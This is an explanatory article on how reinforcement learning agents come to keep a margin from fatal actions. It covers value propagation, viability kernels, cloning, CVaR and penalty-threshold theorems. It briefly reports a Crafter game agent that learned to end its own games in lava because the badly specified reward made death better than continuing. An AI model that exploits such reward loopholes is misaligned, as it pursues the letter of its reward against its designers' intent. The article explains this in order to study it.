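# How learned agents come to avoid states where fatal actions are likely

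## Return, value and fatal actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. An agent can learn to avoid places where a single wrong action would be fatal, even if no programmer wrote that rule. For example, a robot that has learned to cross a landing this way may keep well away from the staircase, even though the shortest route runs along the top step. A robot that learned by copying a human operator may also keep away, but only because the operator did. Explaining why the same behaviour can have such different origins requires a few terms.

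### Rewards and returns

The example for most of the definitions is an agent on a clifftop path, three paces from the gate at the end. A fence guards the first two paces, but at the third it has fallen down, and a step sideways would take the agent over the edge.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a *state* as a snapshot of the information the agent needs to choose its next move. The walker's state is just its position on the path. An *action* is a move available in a state. The walker can only move forward at the first two positions, but it can move forward or sideways at the gap. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This walker's policy gives it a 99% chance of going forward at the gap and a 1% chance of stumbling sideways.

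After every action, the agent receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The designer chooses the rewards, which here are −1 for each ordinary step, 10 for going through the gate and −100 for falling. The −100 is a *failure penalty*, a negative reward for reaching a disaster, and the agent has no separate instruction not to fall.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counted for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

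$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a walk that ends at the gate has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and one that ends in a fall has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 81 = −82.9.

Santana justifies discounting on the grounds that a longer wait makes a reward less certain. Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. A penalty of 100 that lies fifty steps off shrinks to about 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only to about 60 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a delayed reward can outweigh the discounting if it is large enough. A designer can therefore make a distant disaster matter by raising either $\gamma$ or the penalty.

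### Value and the Bellman equation

Each walk has its own return. The *value* of a state is the expected return from it, averaged over all the walks that could follow if the agent keeps to a given policy. From the start of the path, 99 walks in 100 have a return of 6.2 and one has a return of −82.9, so the value is 0.99 × 6.2 − 0.01 × 82.9, or about 5.31. The value of an *action* in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. At the gap, stepping forward has a value of 10 and stepping sideways has a value of −100.

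There is a second way to get the 5.31, and nearly everything in reinforcement learning rests on it. The return from any moment equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the moment after. Averages inherit the same pattern:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

In this equation, called the Bellman equation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The expression in square brackets is the value of the action, averaged over its outcomes if there are several. On the cliff path, the gap has a value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. The position before the gap has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 7.01, and the start has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 7.01 = 5.31, as before.

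This lets an agent improve its estimate for a state after a single step, using the reward it just received and its current estimate for the state it reached, without waiting for the end of the walk. Over many such steps, a loss at the gap lowers the estimates for the positions before it.

### States that are already lost

A *failure state* is one that the designers want the agent never to reach, such as a crash or a death. The designers decide which states count as failures, and *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) allows them to choose any set of states. The harder cases are *dead ends*, which are states that are not failures but from which the agent can no longer avoid failure.

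A car makes a better example than a walker. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) obtains the braking distance by equating the car's kinetic energy with the work of the brakes:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The product $\mu g$ is the hardest braking that the road allows. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving systems, takes 8 metres per second squared as its upper limit when it marks a collision as unavoidable. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) a car braking that hard needs 900/16, or about 56 metres.

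If a barrier now blocks the whole road 50 metres ahead, the car will crash, even though it is undamaged, in its lane and has working brakes. With full braking from this instant, it will hit the barrier 2.5 seconds later at 10 metres per second. At half the original speed, the same car in the same place would need only 14 metres to stop, so the state has to include speed as well as position. At the original speed, a driver who takes a second to react needs 30 metres in addition to the 56 needed for braking.

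Robotics has long had a name for dead ends. *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle* (Parthasarathi and Fraichard, 2007) uses the term "inevitable collision states" for states from which every possible trajectory ends in a collision. According to the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, the region of such states grows with the square of the speed, and for systems without drift, roughly those that can stop instantly at will, it contains only the obstacles themselves. The walker on the cliff path can always stand still, so the path has a failure state at the bottom of the cliff but no dead ends. A runner would face some dead ends because a runner can't stop instantly.

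The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues describe it as the largest safe set, which a system can stay inside indefinitely but cannot leave without failing within finite time. Dead ends are the states outside the kernel that are not themselves failures. A system can be stuck without being in a dead end. For example, a car that has driven into a blind alley and cannot reverse is still in a viable state, because it can stop and stay there without hitting anything.

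Many papers relax the requirement that the system avoid failure for ever. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that some policy keep the system out of failure with high probability over a fixed number of steps. This weaker requirement is often more useful for real-world machines, because almost nothing in the real world is certain to be safe.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), the agent has to learn from experience which states are dead ends, or "irrecoverable" in the paper's terms. An engineer can list the failures, but listing the irrecoverable states would require knowing how the system moves, and the paper does not assume that anyone does.

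### Fatal actions and margins

A *fatal action* leads straight to a failure state or a dead end. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, use an equivalent idea, the "critical set": all pairs of a viable state and an action that leaves the viability kernel. A fatal action can look harmless. Suppose the car is doing 30 metres per second with the barrier 60 metres away. Braking now stops it with nearly 4 metres to spare. Holding its speed for one more second is fatal, because it leaves the car 30 metres from the barrier with no way to stop in time, even though the crash comes more than a second later.

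A perfectly reliable agent would be safe even where fatal actions are available, because it would never take one. The edge of the cliff is inside the viability kernel, and a walker who never stumbles is as safe there as in the middle of a field. An agent that sometimes errs needs a *margin*, which is the distance it keeps from states where a fatal action is available, beyond what it would need if it never erred. This distance may be in metres, in speed, or in the number of steps before such a state can arise. *A Learnable Safety Measure* uses a related scale, grading states by how many of the available actions keep the system viable. A low grade means the agent has to act very precisely.

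Even an agent with a small error rate needs to keep some distance from danger. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues call a policy "δ-safe" if it gives no fatal action a probability above δ. If δ is one in a thousand and each pace along an open edge has one fatal action, a walker who takes a thousand paces can still fall 63% of the time. An equally unsteady walker ten metres inland has almost no risk of going over the edge.

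*Action noise* is any random departure of the executed action from the one the policy prefers, whether caused by a gust of wind, a worn motor or deliberate experiment. Deliberate noise is common because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try different actions. A common method takes the action with the highest estimated value on most steps and a random one on a small fraction of them. *Entropy regularisation* builds the randomness into the objective by having the agent maximise its return plus a bonus proportional to the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A number called the *temperature* sets the size of the bonus.

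### Learning by copying

*Cloning*, or behaviour cloning, does without rewards altogether. A person or another program demonstrates the task, and the demonstrations yield a long list of states, each with the action the demonstrator took there. Training then adjusts the policy until it gives those actions high probability in those states. In the usual form for a finite set of actions, it minimises

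$$-\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the recorded pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a program to label photographs.

That sum includes neither a reward nor the next state. The cloned policy will tend to walk where the demonstrators walked, whether that was two metres from the edge or right along it. If they walked along the edge because they were sure-footed, the policy's training doesn't account for whether it is equally sure-footed. The policy also makes errors, which can take it into states that no demonstrator visited.

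### Whose mistakes the value counts

An agent that learns values learns them for a particular policy. *On-policy learning* estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including the effects of its mistakes, while *off-policy learning* estimates the value of a different policy, usually the best one available.

Two standard algorithms differ in just this respect. After each step both revise their estimate for the action just taken, moving it towards the reward received plus a discounted estimate for what comes next. They fill in the second part differently:

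- SARSA, an on-policy method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next.
- Q-learning, an off-policy method, uses the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it.

At the gap in the fence, the walker stumbles once in a hundred times. On-policy learning gives that position a value of 8.9, while Q-learning gives it 10, because the best policy never stumbles. Both methods assign −100 to the sideways step over the cliff, but Q-learning's value for the position omits the chance that this walker will take that step. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* warns that such an omission is dangerous when penalties are large, and gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. SARSA will find a policy that keeps the robot away from the stairs, because its values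 include the random steps that the robot takes while exploring.

The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" have a second meaning in the literature, which causes confusion. Santana calls a method off-policy if it learns from experience that another policy gathered. A method can be off-policy in this sense but not in the other. Soft actor-critic, a popular entropy-regularised method, is off-policy by Santana's definition because it reuses old experience, but the values it learns account for the randomness of its own policy. For margins, which policy's behaviour the values describe matters much more than where the data came from.

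### Stored values and adjusted probabilities

Q-learning and SARSA are value-based methods. The agent stores an estimate of each action's value in each state, in a table or a neural network, and uses these estimates to choose actions. Q-learning doesn't learn a separate policy. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the policy from the values by assigning all the probability to the action with the largest value.

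*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The policy is a function, typically a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent acts, records the return that followed each action, and changes the parameters a little. In the oldest of these algorithms, REINFORCE, the change after each recorded action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

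where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi$ is the direction that makes the recorded action more likely. A large positive return pushes the probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. One fall therefore counts against every action on the way to the edge, harmless ones included. Over many walks the harmless ones recover, because most walks that contain them end well.

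An agent trained by policy gradient may act without estimating the value of any state. Many modern versions do learn values, but use them only during training, to judge whether a return was better or worse than usual. The question of margins still applies to these agents, because value-based and policy-gradient training both depend on return, and a fall lowers it. In basic policy-gradient training, the returns also come from the agent's own unsteady behaviour, so its missteps affect what it learns without any special arrangement.

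### The claim and its conditions

An agent that learns to maximise long-run return can learn to keep its distance from states where fatal actions are likely, because the losses that follow from entering them lower its return. A cloned policy is not trained to maximise return, so it keeps its distance only if its demonstrators did. This claim holds only under four conditions.

The reward function has to make failure lower the return. Suppose the designer of the cliff path gives a reward of −1 for each step and nothing for reaching the gate, and a fall ends the walk with no extra penalty. If the gate is still far away, the agent then gets the highest return by stepping off the edge at once.

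The value also has to count the agent's own future mistakes. If it is calculated for a walker who never stumbles, passing the gap in the fence does not lower it.

A third condition is that the agent must look far enough ahead. In the car example, the loss comes some time after the action that made it certain, so a heavily discounted return may barely include it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps. An agent that plans at least that far ahead can then predict the failure while it can still be avoided.

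Finally, the agent must have learned from enough failures. The walker falls once in a hundred walks, so an agent that has learned from only fifty walks has a 60% chance of never having seen a fall. In that case, its estimate for the start of the path will be 6.2, the same as if the fence were whole.

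## How value estimates carry danger back to earlier states

When an agent falls, it first lowers its value estimate for the action it was taking. It then lowers its estimate for the state where it usually takes that action, and then for every action that leads to that state. Each step is one application of the Bellman equation, and none requires the agent to have any notion of danger.

### What a single fall changes

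An agent crosses a ledge ten cells long, with a drop along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1. The agent has crossed many times without falling, so its value estimate is −1 for the last cell, −2 for the one before it, and so on back to −10 for the first. On the next crossing it slips off the fourth cell from the end and receives a reward of −100.

That step was worth −101, which is −1 for the step and −100 for the fall. If the learning rule moves an estimate one tenth of the way towards each new outcome, the estimate for the fourth cell from the end drops from −4 to −13.7. The other nine estimates don't change, because the agent had already updated the earlier cells when it passed through them.

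On the next crossing, the fall's effect spreads back one cell. When the agent steps from the fifth cell from the end into the fourth, the outcome is −1 for the step plus −13.7, the fourth cell's estimate, so the estimate for the fifth drops from −5 to −5.97. A crossing later, the sixth drops from −6 to about −6.1. Each safe passage also raises the fourth cell's estimate again, so a single fall barely changes the estimates at the start of the ledge. If falls keep happening, each estimate settles near the average total reward that has followed from that cell, and for the early cells that average includes falls from all the later ones.

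Many algorithms speed this up with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the states the agent has just visited. One fall then lowers the estimates for all of those states at once, with the largest reductions for the most recent ones.

### The ledge in full

Now suppose the agent has a fixed 2.5% chance, on every step along the ledge, of sliding one cell towards the drop instead of moving as intended. It never slips on the ground at either end of the ledge, and the start and finish are level with the row of cells beside the drop. The agent can cross along this edge row in 10 steps, or it can step one row inland before setting out and step back at the far end, which takes 2 extra steps.

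Write $v_n$ for the value of the edge-row cell with $n$ cells still to cross, for an agent that keeps to that row. The Bellman equation gives

$$v_n = -1 + 0.975\,v_{n-1} + 0.025 \times (-100), \qquad v_0 = 0$$

The last cell has a value of −3.5, the one before it −6.9, and the first −31.3. Without slips, the first cell would have a value of −10. The chance of getting across is 0.975 to the tenth power, or 77.6%, so 22.4% of crossings end in a fall. Falls account for 22.4 of the 31.3 on average, and steps account for the other 8.9, which is less than ten because a fall ends the walk early.

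One row inland, a single slip only puts the agent on the edge row. If it steps back at once, it falls only when it slips again during that step. The chance of two slips in a row is 0.025 × 0.025 for each cell, or about 0.64% over the whole crossing, so the expected penalty from falls is 0.64. The agent also spends about half a step, on average, recovering from slips.

| Rows inland | Average steps | Chance of a fall | Average cost, fall = 100 | Average cost, fall = 1,000 |
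|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 22.4% | 31.3 | 232.6 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.64% | 13.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 0.016% | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 0.0004% | 16.5 | 16.5 |

At a penalty of 100 per fall, the best route is one row inland. Moving a second row inland would reduce the expected penalty from falls by about 0.6 but add 2 steps. At a penalty of 1,000, the same move reduces the expected penalty by about 6, so the agent goes two rows inland but no farther.

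The table assumes that an agent that slips always returns to the row it was walking along, which is nearly the best it can do. On the edge row, stepping inland is better than continuing, except on the last cell, where stepping inland carries the same risk of a slip as finishing. The table also leaves out discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected penalty from falls on the edge row shrinks from 22 to about 15, still far more than the penalty for the detour.

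In this example the ledge itself causes the slips, so they affect even the best policy. Q-learning and SARSA therefore both learn to walk inland. If the slips came from the agent's own exploration, Q-learning would ignore them, value the edge row at −10 and the inland route at −12, and choose the edge. The well-known cliff-walking experiment depends on the same difference.

### How unsteady, and how bad

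With a small slip rate $p$ and a penalty of 100, the risk of falling from the edge row lowers the expected return by about 10 × 100 × $p$. The detour lowers it by 2. The two losses are equal when $p$ is 0.002, so an agent that slips on fewer than about 0.2% of its steps does better on the edge. An agent that never slips always takes the edge, however large the penalty, because it has no chance of falling and the edge takes 10 steps instead of 12.

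The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives an example in which more exploration reverses the agent's preference between two actions. From the starting state, the agent can go up, towards a state where random moves are very dangerous, or right. Under Q-learning, going up has a value of 23.28 and going right 19.48. When SARSA explores on 10% of steps, going up still has the higher value, 13.95 compared with 13.04. At 20%, the order reverses, with 7.90 for up and 9.27 for right. The two SARSA cases differ only in how often the agent acts at random.

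The size of the margin follows from the same comparison. To fall from $k$ rows inland, the agent has to slip $k+1$ times in a row. Over $N$ cells, with a penalty $C$, falls therefore cost about $N p^{k+1} C$. Moving from row $k-1$ to row $k$ removes nearly all of the earlier cost, $N p^{k} C$, and adds 2 steps, so it pays as long as

$$N p^{k} C > 2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < \frac{\ln (NC/2)}{\ln (1/p)}$$

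The margin is the largest whole number that satisfies this, so it grows with the logarithm of the penalty. With ten cells and a slip rate of 2.5%, the penalty must be 40 times larger to justify each further row. The second row becomes worthwhile at a penalty of about 320 and the third at about 12,800. The formula gives a threshold of 8 for the first row, but the full calculation gives about 16, because the formula ignores the steps spent recovering from slips and the steps saved by an early fall.

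The slip rate has a stronger effect than the penalty. Doubling the slip rate to 5% while the penalty stays at 100 is just enough to make the second row worthwhile, but doubling the penalty to 200 while the slip rate stays at 2.5% is not.

The margin grows with the logarithm of the penalty because slips are small and independent, so each extra row divides the risk by 40. If a single gust could carry the agent several cells, the risk would shrink more slowly with distance, and the margin would have to grow faster as the penalty rose.

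### A clone on the same ledge

Training a cloned policy involves none of these calculations, because the loss doesn't depend on what happens after each action. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 moves the return-maximising agent a row inland but has no effect on the clone.

A demonstrator that never slips can safely walk along the edge row. A clone that copies its actions perfectly but slips on 2.5% of its steps will fall on 22% of its crossings. If the demonstrator walks one row inland instead, the clone does too, copying a safety margin that it did not work out itself.

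The clone may not learn to step back after a slip, because a demonstrator who walked inland and never slipped left no record of what to do on the edge row. If the clone keeps going forward after a slip, its chance of falling is about 3% per crossing, compared with 0.64% for the agent that steps back. Theorists have derived bounds on how such errors build up.

One way to try to infer the penalty from demonstrations is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* describes it as perhaps the only viable approach when designers cannot write down a reward that covers every disaster, but warns that many different rewards can lead to the same best policy. In the ledge example, a demonstrator who slips on 2.5% of steps and walks one row inland could be responding to any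 penalty from about 16 to about 320. If the demonstrator never slips and walks along the edge, any penalty is consistent with the behaviour.

### Averages and worst cases

The agent one row inland still falls about once in 157 crossings. Moving one more row inland would make falls nearly 40 times rarer, but the agent doesn't do it because the reduced risk is worth less than the two extra steps. The agent maximises its average return, and a penalty of 100 makes a fall equivalent to 100 steps, so it will accept a 1% chance of falling to save anything more than one step. If it also receives a prize of 25 at the finish for keeping to the edge row all the way, the best policy goes back to the edge, where it falls on more than a fifth of its crossings.

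Economists call such an agent *risk-neutral*. It counts every fall in full, but it rates two routes with the same average return as equally good, even if one is perfectly steady and the other occasionally ends in a fall. A larger penalty for falling makes falls rarer. Massiani and colleagues prove that in a system without noise, some finite penalty rules out avoidable failure. They also show that a penalty alone cannot reliably hold an agent to a chosen non-zero risk.

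The other remedy is to change what the agent maximises. *R2L* (2025) argues that expected return does not reflect how much outcomes vary, and lists several replacements. The agent can maximise a chosen quantile of its returns, such as the level it exceeds in 90% of runs. It can pass the return through an exponential function that makes large losses count disproportionately. Or it can maximise the average return of its worst runs, known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

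*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the definition for a continuous return $Z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Z \mid Z \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]\,\bigr]$$

Here $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and at 0 only the worst possible outcome counts.

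On the ledge, with a penalty of 100, the worst tenth of crossings loses about 108 on average along the edge row, 21 one row inland and 17 two rows inland. An agent that maximises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore crosses two rows inland, which the risk-neutral agent does only when the penalty exceeds 320. Averaging over only the worst tenth of runs counts each rare fall ten times, which is much the same as multiplying the penalty by ten. A fall that happens once in a million crossings also counts only ten times, so CVaR at this level gives no further protection against extremely rare disasters.

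*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) tests a trained agent in a gridworld with a safe exit in one corner and a high-risk exit in the opposite one. The high-risk exit is better on average, so a risk-neutral agent should head for it. When the objective was the average over a smaller share of the worst runs, the trained agent reached the high-risk exit less often. If the share is small enough, the best policy avoids that exit altogether.

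Worst-case objectives complicate learning because value estimates can no longer simply be passed back from each state to the one before. An agent halfway along the ledge cannot tell from its position alone whether this crossing will be among the worst tenth, because that also depends on what it has already lost. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of a whole run has no step-by-step Bellman recursion in the original states. The usual fix adds a continuous variable to the state, which restores the recursion but can leave the agent with very few informative rewards along the way. They propose a version with a reward at every step, prove that it converges, and build a form of Q-learning on it.

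According to *Return Capping* (2025), policy-gradient methods usually sample a batch of runs, discard all but the worst fraction $\alpha$, and learn from the rest. This wastes nine runs out of ten when $\alpha = 0.1$. The paper proposes keeping every run but capping high returns, and proves that the objective remains equivalent if the cap is chosen correctly.

### Stored values and look-ahead

An agent that uses a table of values can walk inland without foreseeing the fall, because its stored numbers only summarise how earlier crossings turned out. A *model-based* agent has a description of where each action leads and what penalty it brings, which it can use to work out the consequences of a route before taking it.

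The two kinds of agent can behave identically until the environment changes. Suppose someone builds a fence along the drop. A model-based agent that learns of the fence can recalculate and take the edge row on its next crossing. The agent with the table keeps walking inland until enough exploratory steps along the edge have raised its old estimates.

Psychologists use a similar test on rats. After moderate training to press a lever for sugar pellets, rats press less once they learn to associate the pellets with sickness, even though pressing the lever never made them sick. Rats trained for much longer keep pressing, which suggests a habit.

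A neural network falls between these extremes because it can generalise from one situation to another that is new to it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined an agent trained without a model in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited one feature of a game state at a time and recorded how the network's value estimate changed. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the test states, the estimate was higher with both a visible diamond and the pickaxe than with either one missing. In 82% of cases, water affected the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and weak. These estimates reflect rules of the game, but they don't show that the network simulates what will happen, because a network that had learned the rules would produce the same results in a single evaluation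 without simulating anything.

The Crafter agent also shows that value estimates carry danger back as the reward defines it, even when that definition is bad. Each lost point of health reduced the reward by 0.1, but stepping into lava ended the game with no penalty, and 69% of the agent's games ended that way. Just before the agent stepped in, its food, water or energy was nearly always low, and the estimated value of its state was negative in 72% of cases. The approaching loss of health had lowered the value of the states before it, just as falls do on the ledge, until ending the game at a value of zero was better than continuing. Naderi and colleagues no longer saw this behaviour when they added a penalty of 2 for any death.

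There is also a theoretical argument that capable agents must contain a model of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that one can recover an estimate of the environment from the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent, even if the agent acts partly at random and sees only part of the world. The estimate is better for agents that can handle goals that need more planning. We can infer little about the ledge agent from this result, because that agent has only ever had one goal.

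The best evidence for actual look-ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In safety terms, that push is a fatal action and the position after it is a dead end. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. They would call its behaviour planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

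For the first condition, Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity and found that it indicated which way each box would later move. Evidence for the second is more qualitative. In several puzzles, the network started on an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first proved blocked. To test the third, they altered the internal plan to push the network towards a longer route than it would have chosen. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent itself took the new route in 90% to 99% of trials, and it moved a box along the new route in 56% to 81%. Changes of similar size in random directions worked much less often.

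*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already described a plan in such a network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The paper also reports that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives the network more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the mechanism to individual weights. It identified groups of units that mark the squares along a planned path. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, the units there take negative values, which travel back along the path until the network drops it for another route. Erasing the memory held in these units reduced the network's success rate by 58%, while erasing the memory in the remaining units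 reduced it by 11%.

This resembles the backward spread of danger on the ledge, but it happens much faster. The ledge agent needs many crossings to carry a loss back from a fatal cell, while the Sokoban network carries a warning back from an obstacle as it chooses a move, in a puzzle it may never have seen. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the units to stored action values, but the match isn't exact, because the signal doesn't weaken as a path gets longer, even though each step in the game carries a penalty. The network tends to favor short paths simply because their two ends meet sooner.

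So training without a model can produce look-ahead, at least in a network that does several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second architecture and a second game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Look-ahead also doesn't always decide what a network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the chess network Leela Chess Zero on puzzles with one clearly winning line. In 8,648 of them, intermediate layers picked the winning move, but the final output was a different and usually quieter one. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. The network still represented future moves normally in these positions, but its last layers shifted towards safer play.

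Leela's move-choosing output learns by copying the results of a search, so this caution is partly copied too. It probably helps in ordinary games, but it persists in positions where being cautious loses. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's tendency to guard against the opponent's threats, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a separate, general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had been getting right.

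## Theorems on how large a failure penalty must be

Without slips, and under fairly mild assumptions, some finite penalty keeps the best policy from ever taking a fatal action. The size needed depends on how much the agent can gain in a dead end, how long it can put off the failure, and how heavily it discounts future rewards.

### The penalised problem

One way to get a safe policy is to consider only policies that never fail and pick the one with the highest return. That is hard to do directly, because the designer would first have to know which policies those are. The usual shortcut is to allow every policy and subtract a penalty $p$ when the agent fails:

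$$V_p(s) = \max_\pi \bigl[\,G(s,\pi) - p\,\gamma^{T(s,\pi)}\,\bigr]$$

Here $G$ is the return without the penalty and $T$ is the number of steps until failure. The penalty term is zero for a policy that never fails.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues ask when penalising failure gives the same answer as optimising over safe policies only. They call $V_p$, the value function of the penalised problem, a *safe value function* if every optimal policy for that problem avoids failure from every viable state and is the best of the safe policies.

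It is enough that every state outside the viability kernel is worth less than every state inside it. When time runs in steps, the reward for the action itself also counts, so the exact condition is

$$R_{\text{fatal}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{outside}} V_p \;<\; R_{\text{safe}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{inside}} V$$

$R_{\text{fatal}}$ is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a viable state, $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest reward for any action that does, and $V$ is the value when the agent may use only safe policies. The condition requires the best possible fatal action to be worse than the worst possible safe one. This is stricter than necessary, because it compares the best fatal action in any state with the worst safe action in any state, even if the agent never has to choose between them.

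The proof that some finite penalty achieves this is short. From a viable state, at least one policy never fails, and its return contains no penalty, so raising $p$ can't push the state's value below $V$. From a state outside the kernel, every policy fails within at most $T_f$ steps and so loses at least $\gamma^{T_f} p$. Raising $p$ lowers the values of these states without limit, so a large enough $p$ puts them all below $V$. Beyond that point, the best policy from a viable state never incurs the penalty, so a larger one changes neither its behaviour nor its return.

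### Working out the threshold

The same argument gives a penalty that is always large enough:

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\,R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{fatal}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the most reward an agent could collect outside the kernel before it fails, assuming it receives the highest reward available there, $R_{\text{out}}$, at every step. The second is the immediate advantage of the fatal action over a safe one. The third, $V_{\min}$, is the lowest value of any viable state. A higher $V_{\min}$ allows a smaller penalty because the agent has more to lose. The factor in front of the brackets compensates for discounting, since the penalty can arrive up to $T_f$ steps after the agent enters the dead end.

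Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst viable state is worth 0, and failure follows within ten steps of reaching a dead end. In the worst case, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the fatal action and for each of the eleven steps from the dead end through the failure. Without discounting, these rewards total 12, so the penalty must exceed 12. Discounting raises this threshold because the penalty comes eleven steps after the fatal action and shrinks more than the total reward does. The threshold is 12.7 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 22.9 with 0.9. With 0.5, the rewards total about 2, but the penalty shrinks by a factor of 2,048, so the threshold is 4,095.

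| Discount factor | Failure at once | Within 10 steps | Within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 22.9 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4,095 | 4.2 million |

So a short-sighted agent needs an enormous penalty, and a much larger one if it can put off the failure, because discounting shrinks a penalty more the later it arrives. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. For the car heading for the barrier, the penalty would apply when the braking distance first exceeds the gap, rather than at the crash. At a discount factor of 0.5, this could replace a penalty of thousands with one just above 3. However, designers can rarely list the doomed states.

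*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* contains a parallel lemma in which the agent pays a cost $C$ at every step after failure, for ever. The proof sets the best case for an unsafe action (the highest reward until failure, then $-C$ for ever) against the worst case for a safe one (the lowest reward for ever). Working this through gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

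where $H$ is the longest time to failure. For rewards from 0 to 1 and ten steps, the thresholds are 0.11, 1.9 and 1,023 at the three discount factors. They look smaller because the agent pays them repeatedly. Added up as a single charge at the moment of failure, they come to 10.6, 18.7 and 2,046, and most of what remains of the gap is a difference in how the two papers count steps.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) extends the same comparison to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions itself. The method has to keep its estimates low both for unsafe actions and for actions that the records barely cover, since an untested action can look good just because nothing in the data contradicts its estimate.

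### When staying alive is costly

Looking farther ahead can increase the penalty needed if the agent loses reward while it is safe. If every step gives a reward of −1, inside and outside the kernel alike, and the agent can never reach the goal from the worst viable state, the formula reduces to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, however long failure takes. The thresholds are then 99, 9 and 1 for discount factors of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5, the reverse of the order in the table. Failure ends these losses, and the farther ahead the agent looks, the more of them it can avoid by failing. The Crafter agent that stepped into lava when it was starving had the same incentive.

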